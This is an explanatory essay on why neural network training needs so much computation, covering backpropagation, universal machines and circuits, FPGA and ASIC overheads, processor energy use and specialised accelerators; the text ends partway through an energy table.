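# Specialised and general-purpose computation, the cost of training neural networks, and the compute needed for general intelligence

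## Why is a machine so fast at sums so slow to learn?

A general-purpose computer can run any program. The same processor can work out a payroll, play chess or draw a map, depending on the instructions in its memory. Engineers build special-purpose machines for one job or one family of jobs because such machines are usually faster at that work and use less energy. Neural networks, the kind of program behind chatbots and image recognition, don't fit neatly into either category. A computer trains a network by adjusting millions or billions of numbers inside it, a little at a time, until its outputs match a large body of examples. No programmer writes the rules by which the network turns a question into an answer. Training takes a lot of computation, and large runs occupy thousands of chips for weeks or months. How much computation training has to take matters for a long-running dispute over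 how much computing power is needed for general intelligence, which here means the ability to do most of the intellectual work that people do.

It seems odd that training a neural network takes so much computation when computers do arithmetic so quickly. To multiply two ten-digit numbers on paper, a person works out a hundred single-digit products and then adds them up, which takes most people several minutes. Guinness World Records' *Fastest time to mentally multiply two 8-digit numbers (set of 10)* lists Aaryan Shukla as the record holder. In December 2024 he multiplied ten pairs in 2 minutes 35.41 seconds, or about 15.5 seconds a pair. A processor can multiply two ten-digit numbers with one instruction. *MUL (R64)*, a page in uops.info's public database of instruction timings, shows that recent Intel and AMD chips deliver the full product after four clock cycles. (A clock cycle is one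 tick of the signal that keeps a chip's circuits in step.) At four billion cycles a second, a common speed for such chips, four cycles take a nanosecond. The chip is therefore about fifteen billion times faster than Shukla was with shorter numbers.

By comparison, the language model EngGPT2 took about 23 days to pre-train on up to 512 GPUs, according to its technical report, *EngGPT2* (2026). Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is a highly parallel chip with special circuits for multiplying grids of numbers. The whole project cost around €500,000, which is small by current standards. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman said that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was OpenAI's first training run on more than 100,000 GPUs. Revell (2026), in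 *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, identified them as Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, with 400,000 more on the way.

### Instructions, memory and FLOP

An instruction is a short string of bits that specifies one simple operation and where its numbers are stored. On Intel and AMD chips, the instruction written `IMUL RAX, RBX` multiplies the number in register RAX by the number in register RBX and leaves the result in RAX. A register is a slot inside the processor that holds a single number, here one of 64 binary digits. The processor first fetches the instruction from memory. It then decodes the instruction, which means that the bits switch on the multiplying circuit and connect it to the right two registers. Finally, it executes the instruction and moves on to the next.

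Modern chips overlap these stages heavily. Measurements in uops.info's *IMUL (R64, R64)* show that a multiplication on AMD's Zen 5 takes three cycles, but a core can start three new ones every cycle, as long as none depends on another's result. At four billion cycles a second, one core can compute twelve billion products a second.

Registers hold very little, so the program and most of its data are kept in main memory, on separate chips. Reading from it can take hundreds of cycles, so processors keep copies of recently used data in small, fast stores called caches. Fetching and decoding instructions and moving data also uses energy, often more than the arithmetic does.

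Neural networks mostly use floating-point numbers, which a computer stores as a string of digits plus an exponent, much like scientific notation. One addition or multiplication of two such numbers is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. FLOP measures an amount of work, as kilometres measure distance, while FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second, measures a rate, like kilometres per hour. People often confuse the two, partly because the usual abbreviations look so similar. *EngGPT2*, for example, writes TFLOPS for trillions per second and TFLOPs for trillions in total. Pre-training the model took roughly 235,000 GPU-hours, or 846 million GPU-seconds. The report multiplies this time by the average rate, about 65 trillion FLOP/s per GPU by its figures, to get a total of 5.5 × 10²² FLOP.

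A machine that did one operation every nanosecond would need about 1.7 million years to do that many operations. Training is slow because it takes an enormous number of steps, not because the chips are slow at each one. The remaining question is why it takes so many.

### A network with three weights

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies its input numbers by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the products, and passes the sums through a simple function whose graph is not a straight line. *The Computer Architecture of AI (in 2024)*, an explainer for readers with a hardware background, similarly describes a layer as a matrix multiplication combined with a nonlinear operation. The network's parameters are its weights and any other numbers set during training.

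Take a network with two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and three weights. The first layer computes

$$h = \max(0,\; w_1x_1 + w_2x_2)$$

and the second computes the output, $y = w_3h$. The "max" is the nonlinear part: it replaces any negative sum with zero. Without it the two layers would collapse into one, since $w_3(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2)$ is only another weighted sum of the inputs, and stacking more layers would gain nothing.

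Suppose the task is addition, so the right output for inputs 1 and 2 is 3. Training normally starts from random weights, say $w_1 = 0.5$, $w_2 = 0.25$ and $w_3 = 2$.

The forward pass runs the network with its current weights. The first layer gives $h = 0.5 \times 1 + 0.25 \times 2 = 1$, and the output is $y = 2 \times 1 = 2$. The error is $2 - 3 = -1$. Training needs a single measure of how bad the output is, called the loss. A common choice is half the square of the error, which here is 0.5.

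The next step is to calculate the gradient for each weight, which is the rate at which the loss changes as that weight grows. For this loss, it equals the error times the effect of the weight on the output. The last weight, $w_3$, multiplies $h$, which is 1, so its gradient is $-1 \times 1 = -1$. The other two weights affect the output through $w_3$, so their gradients include its value, 2. This gives $-1 \times 2 \times 1 = -2$ for $w_1$, whose input is 1, and $-1 \times 2 \times 2 = -4$ for $w_2$, whose input is 2. All three gradients are negative, so raising any of the weights slightly would lower the loss. Researchers call this method of working back from the output backpropagation.

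Finally the computer moves each weight a little way against its gradient. With a step size of 0.01:

| Weight | Before | Gradient | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| $w_1$ | 0.50 | −2 | 0.52 |
| $w_2$ | 0.25 | −4 | 0.29 |
| $w_3$ | 2.00 | −1 | 2.01 |

A second forward pass gives $h = 1.10$ and $y = 2.211$. The answer has moved from 2 towards 3, but it is still wrong.

The first answer took four additions and multiplications, and correcting the weights took eleven more, while a processor does the same sum with one instruction. A worse problem is that a single example doesn't show which coefficient is wrong. Before the step, the network was in effect computing $1.0x_1 + 0.5x_2$, so only the coefficient of $x_2$ needed to change, but the step moved both. If the computer repeats this one example until the error disappears, the network returns 3 for 1 and 2, but roughly 7 instead of 6 for 5 and 1. Only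 examples with other pairs of numbers can move the weights towards values that add correctly in general. The steps also have to stay small, because a gradient describes the slope at the current weights and is a poor guide to what happens far from them.

Training a large network follows the same sequence with billions of weights, but averages the gradient over a batch of examples before changing them. After training, the weights stay fixed. Running the trained network on new inputs is called inference, and it needs only the forward pass. Training also stores a gradient for every weight, among other things, and *The Computer Architecture of AI (in 2024)* puts the memory needed to train a large language model at about three times that needed for inference.

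### Learning to multiply

Researchers have run the comparison between instruction and network directly, by training networks to do multiplication. As a procedure, long multiplication is very short. Number the digits of the two factors from the right, starting at zero, and call them $u_0, u_1, \dots$ and $v_0, v_1, \dots$, with zeros wherever a factor has run out of digits. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, split the work into columns, and the total for column $k$ is

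$$T_k = C_{k-1} + u_0v_k + u_1v_{k-1} + \dots + u_kv_0$$

where $C_{k-1}$ is the carry from the column to the right, or zero in the first column. The last digit of $T_k$ goes into the answer, and whatever stands in front of it becomes the next carry, $C_k$. For 12 × 34, the units column is 2 × 4 = 8. The tens column is 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10, so write 0 and carry 1. The hundreds column is 1 × 3 plus the carry, which makes 4, and the answer is 408. A child can learn this from a page of explanation and some practice.

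In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026) trained small networks to multiply four-digit numbers without writing out any working. The networks were transformers, the design behind current language models, with 4.8 million parameters, not counting those that encode the input symbols. Training used a million examples and ran for 100,000 steps of 128 problems each, so each network saw 12.8 million problems with their answers, counting repeats. When the digits were separated by spaces, the best of three runs got 89% of problems held back from training exactly right, and the others got 80% and 78%. The only run without spaces got 1%.

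Even if each of those 12.8 million problems used each parameter only once, training would have taken about 60 trillion multiplications, and the true number is much higher. The circuits that carried them out can multiply two four-digit numbers correctly in a nanosecond. The network gets no benefit from this, because the chip is multiplying weights by intermediate values, and the four-digit factors exist only as a row of symbols at the input. An AI system does not become good at arithmetic by running on hardware that is, any more than a person becomes good at chemistry by having a metabolism. It can, however, use a calculator program, as people do.

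How much training a skill takes also depends heavily on what the examples contain. When Bai and colleagues trained a network on only questions and answers, it got less than 1% of four-digit products right, and a network with six times as many layers did no better. When they included the intermediate steps of the calculation in the training examples and then gradually removed them, a two-layer network reached 100%. The network of Satariyan and colleagues also reached 100%, after only 13,000 training steps, when it could write out its working. These are small networks on one narrow task, so the results don't show what a large model can do. But they do show that a procedure that takes almost no computation to carry out can take little training to learn with help and still be very hard to learn without it.

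### Three questions that are easily run together

The puzzle in the heading mixes up several things, and so do many arguments about computing power and intelligence. It helps to keep these apart:

1. How fast can a machine carry out a procedure that somebody already knows?
2. How much work does it take to find a procedure by learning?
3. How much of either does general intelligence require?

A chip can multiply in a nanosecond because people worked out the method centuries ago and engineers have since built it into transistors, so there is nothing left to discover. Its speed now depends on engineering, above all on how closely the machine fits the job. Such specialisation exists at several levels: a circuit can do a single operation, a chip can handle a single family of tasks, an algorithm can exploit the structure of one problem, and parts of the brain handle particular work such as vision.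 A large gain at one level does not imply a similar gain at another.

Machine learning is useful when nobody can write the procedure down. In his Stratechery interview, Brockman traced the idea to Alan Turing's 1950 paper on machine intelligence. Turing thought it too hard to program all the rules of conversation by hand, and proposed building a "child machine" that a teacher could instruct with rewards and punishments. As a programmer, Brockman was struck that a machine that learns might solve problems whose solutions the programmer doesn't already understand, which ordinary programming can't do. Learning requires a search through possible settings of the weights, guided by examples. Faster chips make the search take less time but don't reduce the number of operations in it.

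A fast chip is not enough for general intelligence. Suppose a computer matched the brain in operations per second, on any estimate of the brain's capacity. With random weights in its memory, it would still produce nonsense, just as the three-weight network did before training, only much faster. It would have enough computing power to run an intelligent program, but it would still need the program. Finding one through training takes additional compute, and could take far more. Developers only need to train each model once, since anyone with a copy of the finished weights can use them without repeating the training, but every answer the model gives requires more inference compute. A claim about how much computing general intelligence needs is therefore incomplete unless it specifies whether the amount is a rate for running the system, in FLOP/s, or a total for training it, in FLOP.

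## What does it cost in theory to build a machine that can run any program?

In 1936 Alan Turing showed that a single machine with fixed rules can do the work of any other computing machine, given a written description of that machine, which we would now call a program. Computer scientists call such a machine universal. Because the imitation follows a definite procedure, theorists can count the extra steps it takes. This count is one measure of the extra time, energy or hardware that a general machine uses for a task compared with a machine built for it.

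A Turing machine has a tape divided into cells, with one symbol in each, and a head that reads and writes one cell at a time. The machine is always in one of a few internal states. For each combination of state and symbol, a rule gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state. The three rules below add one to a binary number. The machine starts on the rightmost digit, in a state called "carry".

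| State | Symbol read | Symbol written | Move | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| carry | 1 | 0 | left | carry |
| carry | 0 | 1 | none | stop |
| carry | blank | 1 | none | stop |

Given 1011, which is eleven, the machine turns the last two 1s into 0s and the 0 before them into a 1. It stops after three steps with 1100, which is twelve.

A universal machine stores this table as a string of symbols. It also stores the adder's current state and a copy of the adder's tape, with a mark where the adder's head would be. To imitate the adder's first step, it does the following:

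1. It reads the stored state, "carry", and the marked symbol, 1.
2. It searches the table for the rule that starts with that pair.
3. It writes 0 over the marked 1, moves the mark one cell to the left and stores "carry" as the next state.

The universal machine repeats this until the stored state is "stop". None of its own rules are specific to addition, so it would sort a list if the table were replaced with one for sorting. A processor that fetches, decodes and executes instructions works on the same principle.

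Searching the table takes longer if the imitated machine has more rules, but not if it runs longer, so the search only multiplies the running time by a constant. Travelling between the table and the mark could be a bigger problem, because the mark may move far away. Salamon and Wehar (2026), in *A Different Proof of the Time Hierarchy Theorem*, solve this by writing copies of the description at equal intervals along the tape, so that one is always nearby. They consider only two-tape machines, for which the imitation takes time proportional to the number of steps times the length of the description. The slowdown for any particular program therefore doesn't grow with the length of the run.

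### Where the logarithm comes from

The slowdown grows when the imitated machine has more tapes than the universal one. Extra tapes don't let a machine compute anything new, but they can save time because each has its own head, which moves independently. A universal machine with one tape can store the others side by side, as tracks on its own tape, but the cells it needs to read may then be far apart. If it travels between them at every step, imitating a run of $T$ steps can take about $T^2$ steps. Hennie had already shown that some computations that take $T$ steps on two tapes need about $T^2$ on one.

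The slowdown is much smaller with two tapes. Hennie and Stearns (1966), in *Two-Tape Simulation of Multitape Turing Machines*, proved that a two-tape machine can imitate $T$ steps of a machine with any fixed number of tapes in $O(T \log T)$ steps, meaning at most some constant times $T \log T$. Their method brings the symbols to the head by sliding each track until the symbol needed next is in a central "home" column. Sliding a whole track at every step would be as slow as moving the head to the symbols, so they divide the columns on either side of home into areas of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, each with a spare upper row for overflow. Most moves then disturb only the areas closest to home.

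In the worked example, a track holds the letters of "the quick gray fox jump", with the "y" of "gray" in the home column. To move one letter to the left, the machine brings the "a" into the home column and puts the "y" in a spare space on the right. The next letter, "r", is in a block of four in the third area. The machine moves "r" to the home column and the other three letters into the two nearer areas, which they fill exactly. It also rearranges the letters on the right. This move takes longer, but it leaves both letters and free spaces close to home, so the next few moves are quick.

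A rearrangement that reaches area $i$ takes at most $\beta 2^i$ steps, where $\beta$ is a constant, and it can happen at most $T/2^{i-2}$ times during the run. The total for one track is therefore at most

$$\sum_{i=1}^{\log_2 T+2} \beta 2^i \cdot \frac{T}{2^{i-2}} = 4\beta T(\log_2 T+2).$$

Large rearrangements take many steps but are rare, and each size of rearrangement adds the same amount, $4\beta T$, to the bound. The bound contains a logarithm because the number of sizes grows by one each time $T$ doubles.

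For a run of one billion steps, $\log_2 T$ is about 30. Ignoring constants, a machine running a billion steps a second would need 30 seconds for $T \log_2 T$ steps and about 32 years for $T^2$. Even for the 5.5 × 10²² operations used to pre-train EngGPT2, the logarithm is only about 76. According to Salamon and Wehar, nobody has yet found how to remove the logarithmic factor when the number of tapes is unlimited.

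### Turning a program into a circuit

A related theorem goes in the opposite direction, from a program to fixed hardware. The hardware is a circuit, a network of gates joined by wires that never move. Each gate computes a new bit from one or two others. Fixed wiring is awkward for a program, because which memory cell the program reads next often depends on the data.

In 1979 Nicholas Pippenger and Michael Fischer showed that a circuit of $O(T \log T)$ gates can simulate any $T$-step computation on inputs of a given length. Lipton (2009), in *Oblivious Turing Machines and a "Crock"*, explains the proof. It first converts the machine into an "oblivious" one, whose heads follow the same path whatever the input bits are. Each step can then become a small block of gates, wired from the blocks that last changed the same cells. The conversion adds a factor of $\log T$, and the blocks add only a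 constant factor. Lipton compares the method to a sorting network, which compares and swaps items in an order fixed in advance.

*Pushdown Reachability Requires $N^2$ Time on Multitape Turing Machines* (Majumdar, 2026) uses a recursive version that makes the logarithm easy to see. Level $j$ of the recursion contains $2^j$ smaller computations, each of length about $T/2^j$. Every level therefore takes about $T$ time, and there are about $\log_2 T$ levels.

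The theorem gives an upper limit on the size of the circuit, and a good circuit may be far smaller, since its designer doesn't have to follow the program's steps. Lipton noted in 2009 that nobody had ruled out the surprising possibility that every computation taking $n^{100}$ steps on an input of length $n$ has a circuit whose size is only proportional to $n$. The small overhead in these theorems comes from imitating a given procedure. The theorems don't establish how much a designer could gain by finding a different procedure that suits fixed hardware better.

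### A circuit that can stand in for any other

Leslie Valiant combined the two ideas in 1976 by designing a universal circuit. Its wires are fixed, but a user can make it behave like any circuit up to a chosen size $n$ by setting extra input bits. *Pushing the Limits of Valiant's Universal Circuits* (Liu, Yu and colleagues) describes how it works. The circuit contains $n$ programmable gates, each of which can compute any function of two bits. Some of the switches between the gates either pass two signals straight through or swap them, and others select one of two signals. The extra bits act as the program by setting the gates and switches.

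Valiant's circuit has $O(n \log n)$ gates, nearly all of them in the switches. A counting argument shows why it can't be much smaller. Each gate in the imitated circuit can take its inputs from any of up to $n$ places, and specifying one of them takes about $\log_2 n$ bits. Specifying all the connections takes on the order of $n \log n$ bits, even if circuits that differ only in the numbering of their gates count as the same. The universal circuit takes all those bits as input, so it needs at least on the order of $n \log n$ gates to act on them. *Universal Quantum Circuits* (2008) confirms that Valiant's design is within a constant factor of the theoretical minimum.

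That constant matters in practice. Valiant's best version has about $19n\log_2 n$ gates, and Liu and colleagues reduced this to about $12n\log_2 n$. From the sizes they report, their universal circuit for a 64-bit adder with 674 inputs and gates is roughly 90 times as large as the adder itself. For SHA-256, a function that produces a digital fingerprint of a file, the ratio is roughly 190. The overhead therefore only about doubles, even though the SHA-256 circuit is about 300 times as large as the adder.

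The theorems also don't account for the wires between gates. A reader who teaches the Pippenger–Fischer theorem points out in a comment under Lipton's post that in its circuits, the number of gates within $d$ connections of a given gate grows exponentially with $d$. On a flat chip, the area within a distance $d$ grows only with $d^2$, so some wires have to be long, and long wires take up space and use time and energy. An older construction by John Savage needs about $T^2$ gates but fits on a flat grid with short wires, so the circuit with fewer gates isn't necessarily the better one to build.

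### Measuring the gap on real chips

A field-programmable gate array, or FPGA, is a practical device close to Valiant's circuit. Its basic parts are look-up tables, small memories that store an output for every combination of inputs, and programmable switches connect them. A designer can rewire the chip after manufacture by loading new settings. The circuits of an application-specific integrated circuit, or ASIC, are fixed in the factory. Comparing the two shows how much overhead rewirable hardware adds. It doesn't show the gap between an ASIC and a CPU, because a CPU's wiring is fixed and only its instructions change.

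Kuon and Rose (2007), in *Measuring the Gap Between FPGAs and ASICs*, used software to lay out the same designs on an FPGA and as ASICs, and to calculate the speed and power of each version. Both versions used 90-nanometre technology, the manufacturing generation of the mid-2000s. The FPGA was Altera's Stratix II, and the ASICs used STMicroelectronics' library of standard cells, which are small ready-made circuits. A conference version of the study with the same title (Kuon and Rose, 2006) lists 23 designs, including encryption circuits, an Ethernet controller and a ray tracer for computer graphics. They rejected any design if the register counts from the two sets of tools differed by more than 5%, since the two chips might then not have been doing the same job in the same way.

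For area, they counted only the FPGA blocks that a design used and the wiring around those blocks. For speed, they compared the slowest path a signal took through each chip. They calculated power with both versions running at 33 megahertz, so each did the same work in the same time. Dynamic power is the power a chip uses when its signals change. The table gives the average ratio of FPGA to ASIC, so higher numbers are worse for the FPGA.

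| Blocks used in the FPGA | Area | Delay, fastest FPGAs | Delay, slowest FPGAs | Dynamic power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain logic only | 35 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 14 |
| Logic and fixed multipliers | 25 | 3.5 | 4.6 | 12 |
| Logic and fixed memories | 33 | 3.5 | 4.8 | 14 |
| Logic, multipliers and memories | 18 | 3.0 | 4.1 | 7.1 |

For plain logic, the area ratio ranged from 17 to 54 depending on the design. The area and delay penalties multiply, because an FPGA that is 3.4 times slower needs at least 3.4 copies of a circuit to match the ASIC's output. Those copies take about 119 times the ASIC's area, even if the work divides perfectly among them.

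Most of the extra area is used for connections. Kuon and Rose examined a model of another commercial FPGA and found that its look-up tables and flip-flops (which store single bits) took up only 3.4% of the area of a logic cluster and its surrounding wiring. The rest was mostly circuitry for making the connections programmable. An ASIC needs about the same area for the logic but can connect it with plain metal wires. This difference alone would make the FPGA about 29 times as large (100 divided by 3.4), close to the measured 35. Valiant's circuit also has far more switches than programmable gates.

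These ratios come from fairly small designs on one generation of chips. Earlier work cited by Kuon and Rose found that the delay of a look-up table relative to an ASIC gate stayed fairly constant from 250 down to 90 nanometres, although density and power varied more. Other studies they cite found that circuits drawn entirely by hand could be three to eight times faster than standard-cell ones, so the gap between an FPGA and the best possible fixed circuit is wider than the table shows.

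FPGA makers narrow the gap by building some fixed parts into the chip. A fixed multiplier is almost as compact as one in an ASIC, because only its connections to the rest of the chip need to be programmable. Fixed multipliers save area but often don't make a design faster. Two of the designs, which multiplied 32-bit numbers, ran more slowly with the chip's fixed 36-bit multipliers than with plain logic. Kuon and Rose estimated that a design using every fixed block on the Stratix II would need only about 4.7 times the area of an ASIC. Few designs come close, because the manufacturer decides how many multipliers and memories each chip has, and customers pay for them even if their designs don't use them.

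## Where does a general-purpose processor spend its energy?

An FPGA's overhead comes mostly from its programmable connections, while a CPU's comes from handling instructions and fetching the numbers they work on.

*Domain-Specific Hardware Accelerators* (Dally, Turakhia and Han, 2020) compares the energy needed to add two numbers with the energy a processor uses to carry out the add instruction. In 28-nanometre technology, a circuit that adds two 32-bit whole numbers uses about 63 femtojoules (a femtojoule is 10⁻¹⁵ joules). The ARM A-15, a phone and tablet processor built in the same technology, uses over 250,000 femtojoules to carry out the instruction, about 4,000 times as much as the addition itself. The ratio is rough because the two figures come from separate studies, but the gap is much too wide for that to matter.

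Engineers call the larger figure energy per instruction. Grochowski and Annavaram define it in *Energy per Instruction Trends in Intel® Microprocessors* as the energy a processor uses for each instruction it executes.

### Following one addition

On a modern processor like the A-15, an addition goes through roughly these steps:

1. The processor predicts which way the program will branch and fetches the next instructions from a cache, before it has finished the calculation that decides the branch.
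2. It decodes the instruction.
3. It assigns the instruction's registers to slots in a larger set of physical registers. Two unrelated instructions that happen to use the same register name then don't have to wait for each other.
4. It holds the instruction in a queue until both numbers are ready. Later instructions can overtake it.
5. It reads the two numbers from the registers.
6. The adder adds them, for 63 femtojoules.
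7. The processor stores the sum, and makes it permanent once it has confirmed the earlier predictions. After a wrong prediction it discards the work done since then, and the energy is lost.

Most of this machinery is there to make programs run faster. A program is a single sequence of instructions, and the processor has to determine, while running it, which instructions it can safely carry out at the same time. The designer of an ASIC works this out once, when designing the chip.

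Simpler processors carry out instructions in order and without prediction, but they still spend over 90% of their energy on overhead, compared with over 99.9% for the more elaborate kind, according to Dally, Turakhia and Han. *Efficient Embedded Computing* (Dally, Balfour and colleagues, 2008) broke down the energy use of one such processor. Supplying instructions took 42% of the energy, supplying data 28%, and the clock and control logic 24%. Arithmetic took the remaining 6%, but two-fifths of that went on tasks such as updating loop counters and calculating memory addresses, which left about 3.5% of the total for useful arithmetic. Reading one instruction from the processor's small cache took 107 picojoules, while an average arithmetic operation took 10.

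A programmable processor can avoid much of this overhead. The same team designed a processor, ELM, that keeps up to 64 instructions in a tiny store beside the arithmetic units. Reading one bit of an instruction from there takes 0.1 picojoules instead of 3.4. With similar small stores for data, ELM used 23 times less energy than the ordinary simple processor, and only 1.5 to 3 times as much as an ASIC. But these results are for tasks like encryption and signal filtering, in which a processor repeats a short loop many times. Server programs jump around much more, so a tiny store would often hold the wrong instructions. Much of the energy a CPU uses on instructions comes from having to run any program, including ones like these.

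Energy use limits a chip's speed as well as adding to the electricity bill. The power a chip draws equals its energy per operation multiplied by its operations per second, and a server processor can get rid of only about 100 watts of heat. At 250 picojoules an instruction, 100 watts is enough for 400 billion instructions a second. If the chip had to power only adders, the same 100 watts would be enough for 1.6 million billion additions a second.

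Until the mid-2000s, each new generation of transistors eased the problem by running at a lower voltage. By 2012 that had nearly stopped. *The Rise and Fall of Dark Silicon* (Hardavellas, 2012) reports that the number of transistors on a chip had grown tenfold in a decade while the supply voltage had fallen by only 30%. Designers could fit more circuits on a chip than they could switch on at once, and the part that has to stay off is called "dark silicon". Hardavellas proposed filling it with many specialised circuits and powering only those the current task needs.

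### Turning a processor into a video encoder

Hameed, Qadeer and colleagues (2011) specialised a general-purpose chip step by step to find out where the gap between processors and ASICs comes from (*Understanding Sources of Inefficiency in General-Purpose Chips*). The task was to compress high-definition video into the H.264 format. An encoder saves space by describing each block of 16 × 16 pixels as a shifted copy of part of another image, plus a small correction. Searching for the best match and refining it to a fraction of a pixel took 92% of the running time. Predicting blocks from their neighbours and transforming the corrections took another 7%. The last stage, entropy coding, which packs the results into as few bits as possible, took 1.6%.

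The starting point was a chip with four simple processors. Each frame of video took about 8.6 billion instructions at about 140 picojoules each, which comes to 1.2 joules. At 30 frames a second, that would be 36 watts, while a phone chip has a power budget of around one watt. An ASIC doing the same job used 500 times less energy. The processors would also have needed 500 times the ASIC's area to match its speed.

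The team first added parallel units like those in ordinary CPUs and GPUs. One instruction could now process 8 to 18 pixel values at once, and the processor could start two or three operations per cycle. The team also merged some common instruction sequences into single instructions. These changes cut energy use by a factor of 10, but the chip still used 50 times as much energy as the ASIC.

Next, Hameed and colleagues built hardware for the specific calculations in H.264. For the matching stage, they added an array of 256 small units that sums the pixel-by-pixel differences between two whole blocks in one cycle. The pixels sit in registers that can shift the entire image in any direction, also in one cycle, so the chip can test the next position without reloading everything. They called the instructions that drive such hardware "magic" because nobody could derive them from the program code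 alone.

| Version | Energy, relative to the ASIC | Saving over the first version |
|---|---|---|
| Four general-purpose processors | 500 | 1 |
| With general parallel units | 50 | 10 |
| With instructions built for the algorithm | 3 | 160 |
| ASIC | 1 | 500 |

The third version was still a programmable processor, and it matched the ASIC's speed in a comparable area. Whether it still counted as general-purpose is debatable, because each stage needed two or three custom hardware units. Hameed and colleagues concede that some people might say they had simply built an ASIC inside a processor, but they reply that a programmer could still change the algorithm later, which is much harder with an ASIC.

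An ASIC doesn't fetch or decode instructions, but removing that work from the original chip would have saved less than a quarter of its energy. Most of the energy went to the data caches, the registers, the control circuits and the stores that hold half-finished instructions between stages. Even if only the arithmetic units had used energy, the chip's energy use would have fallen by a factor of 20.

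That leaves a factor of 25 between the energy used by the processor's arithmetic units alone and by the whole ASIC. The ASIC uses less energy on each operation and needs fewer operations. The processor's arithmetic units use 7 picojoules per instruction, one-twentieth of the 140-picojoule total, but the operations that video encoding needs are mostly on numbers of 8 to 16 bits and take a few tenths of a picojoule. General arithmetic circuits are built for wider numbers. Many of the processor's instructions also do no work on pixels, because they only move data or calculate where it is.

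The factor of 500 doesn't generalise to other tasks. A floating-point operation takes roughly ten times the energy of these small integer operations, so the same overhead is a smaller share of the total. Hameed and colleagues estimated that a processor with ten floating-point units working in parallel would be close to the best possible efficiency for programs that suit it. Neural networks use mostly floating-point arithmetic or short integers in very regular patterns, and AI chips spread the overhead over more arithmetic by multiplying small matrices with a single instruction.

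### The part that doesn't speed up

The general parallel units sped up entropy coding by a factor of only 1.1 and hardly changed its energy use, while the other stages ran 10 to 30 times faster. Entropy coding handles symbols one after another, and what it does with each depends on what came before, so the work can't be split across the extra units.

A stage that takes 1.6% of the time may seem too small to worry about. Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, shows why it isn't. If a fraction $f$ of a program's running time gets $s$ times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole program speeds up by

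$$S = \frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}.$$

Suppose a single processor runs the encoder's stages one after another, and special hardware makes everything except entropy coding 500 times faster. Then $f = 0.984$ and

$$S = \frac{1}{0.016 + 0.984/500} \approx 56.$$

Entropy coding takes up 89% of the remaining time. Even if the other stages took no time, the speedup would be only 62.5 times. In the experiment, different processors worked on different stages at the same time, but the slowest stage still limited the speed of the rest.

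For entropy coding, Hameed and colleagues had to rewrite the algorithm so that one instruction of constant length replaced a loop whose number of rounds was unpredictable. They also added a small store for the most-used values. These changes made the stage 17 times faster and cut its energy use by a factor of 8. In the worked example, the same gain in speed at this stage would raise the overall speedup from 56 to about 340. Sequential work can gain from specialisation, but much less than parallel work does, and somebody usually has to find a better algorithm first.

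### Aligning genes 150,000 times faster

Dally, Turakhia and Han attribute the gains of accelerators to four sources: operations designed for the task, parallelism, small memories close to the circuits that use them, and less overhead. Their main example is Darwin, an accelerator for genetics. Among other tasks, it lines up two DNA sequences so that as many letters as possible match, allowing for gaps where one sequence has gained or lost letters.

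The standard method, the Smith–Waterman algorithm, fills in a table with a row for each letter $r_i$ of one sequence and a column for each letter $q_j$ of the other. For every cell it computes

$$\begin{aligned}
I(i,j) &= \max\{H(i,j-1)-o,\; I(i,j-1)-e\}\\
D(i,j) &= \max\{H(i-1,j)-o,\; D(i-1,j)-e\}\\
H(i,j) &= \max\{0,\; I(i,j),\; D(i,j),\; H(i-1,j-1)+W(r_i,q_j)\}
\end{aligned}$$

Here $H$ is the best score of any alignment that ends at that cell, and $I$ and $D$ are the best scores of alignments that end there with a gap in one sequence or the other. Opening a gap subtracts $o$ from the score, extending it subtracts $e$, and $W$ is the score for pairing the two letters. Suppose $o = 3$, $e = 1$ and a matching pair scores 2. If the cell to the left has $H = 7$ and $I = 5$, then $I$ for the new cell is 4. If the cell above has $H = 4$ and $D = 2$, then $D$ is 1. If the cell diagonally above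 and to the left has $H = 6$ and the letters match, pairing them gives 8, the highest of the options. The computer stores 8 and a pointer to the diagonal cell, so that it can trace back the best alignment at the end.

An Intel Xeon server processor performs about 35 arithmetic and logical operations and 15 memory reads and writes for each cell, which take 37 clock cycles and 81,000 picojoules. A circuit in Darwin evaluates all three equations in one cycle, using 3.1 picojoules. That is 26,000 times less energy, even though Darwin's 40-nanometre technology is much older than the Xeon's 14-nanometre technology. Evaluating the equations takes only 0.3 of the 3.1 picojoules, and storing the 4-bit pointer takes the other 2.8.

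The specialised circuit is 37 times faster and 26,000 times more energy-efficient than the Xeon, and its efficiency makes the larger speedup possible. Each circuit takes up 0.004 square millimetres, so Darwin has 4,096 of them. Together they fill in 4,096 cells using about 13 nanojoules, less than a sixth of the energy the Xeon uses to fill in one.

The circuits can work in parallel because each cell in the table depends only on the cells to its left, above it, and diagonally above and to the left. The cells along any diagonal from lower left to upper right are therefore independent, and Darwin computes 64 of them at a time for each of 64 separate alignments. A few circuits sit idle at the corners of each table, so the gain from parallelism is 4,034 rather than 4,096. Multiplying this by 37 gives a total gain of about 150,000.

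This also depends on each circuit having a small memory of its own. If all 4,096 circuits sent their pointers to the main memory instead, they would need to write nearly 2 terabytes a second, which is more than a chip's external connections could carry.

The ratio of 150,000 is partly due to the choice of baseline. The Xeon code didn't use the processor's vector instructions, which handle several numbers at a time. The ratio also compares clock cycles, so it equals a ratio of times only if both chips run at the same clock rate. Dally and colleagues also report a more even comparison, using a related version of the algorithm and a CPU program written for vector instructions. A GPU did 25 times as much work per joule as the CPU, an FPGA 4 times as much as the GPU, and an ASIC 16 times as much as the FPGA, so the ASIC did about 1,600 times as much as the CPU. The GPU version took one day to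 write, and the FPGA version took two months.

### When arithmetic is nearly free

Darwin spends nine times as much energy storing a 4-bit pointer as it does on the arithmetic that produces it. Other accelerators have the same problem, because moving data costs so much more than computing with it. Dally (2019), in *The Future of Computing*, gives these figures for 45-nanometre technology, based largely on work by the Stanford engineer Mark Horowitz:

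| Operation on 32-bit numbers | Energy (picojoules) | Relative to an addition |
|---|---|---|
| Add two integers | 0.1 | 1 |
| Multiply two floating-point numbers | 3.7 | 37 |
| Read one from a small memory nearby (kilobytes) | 5 | 50 |
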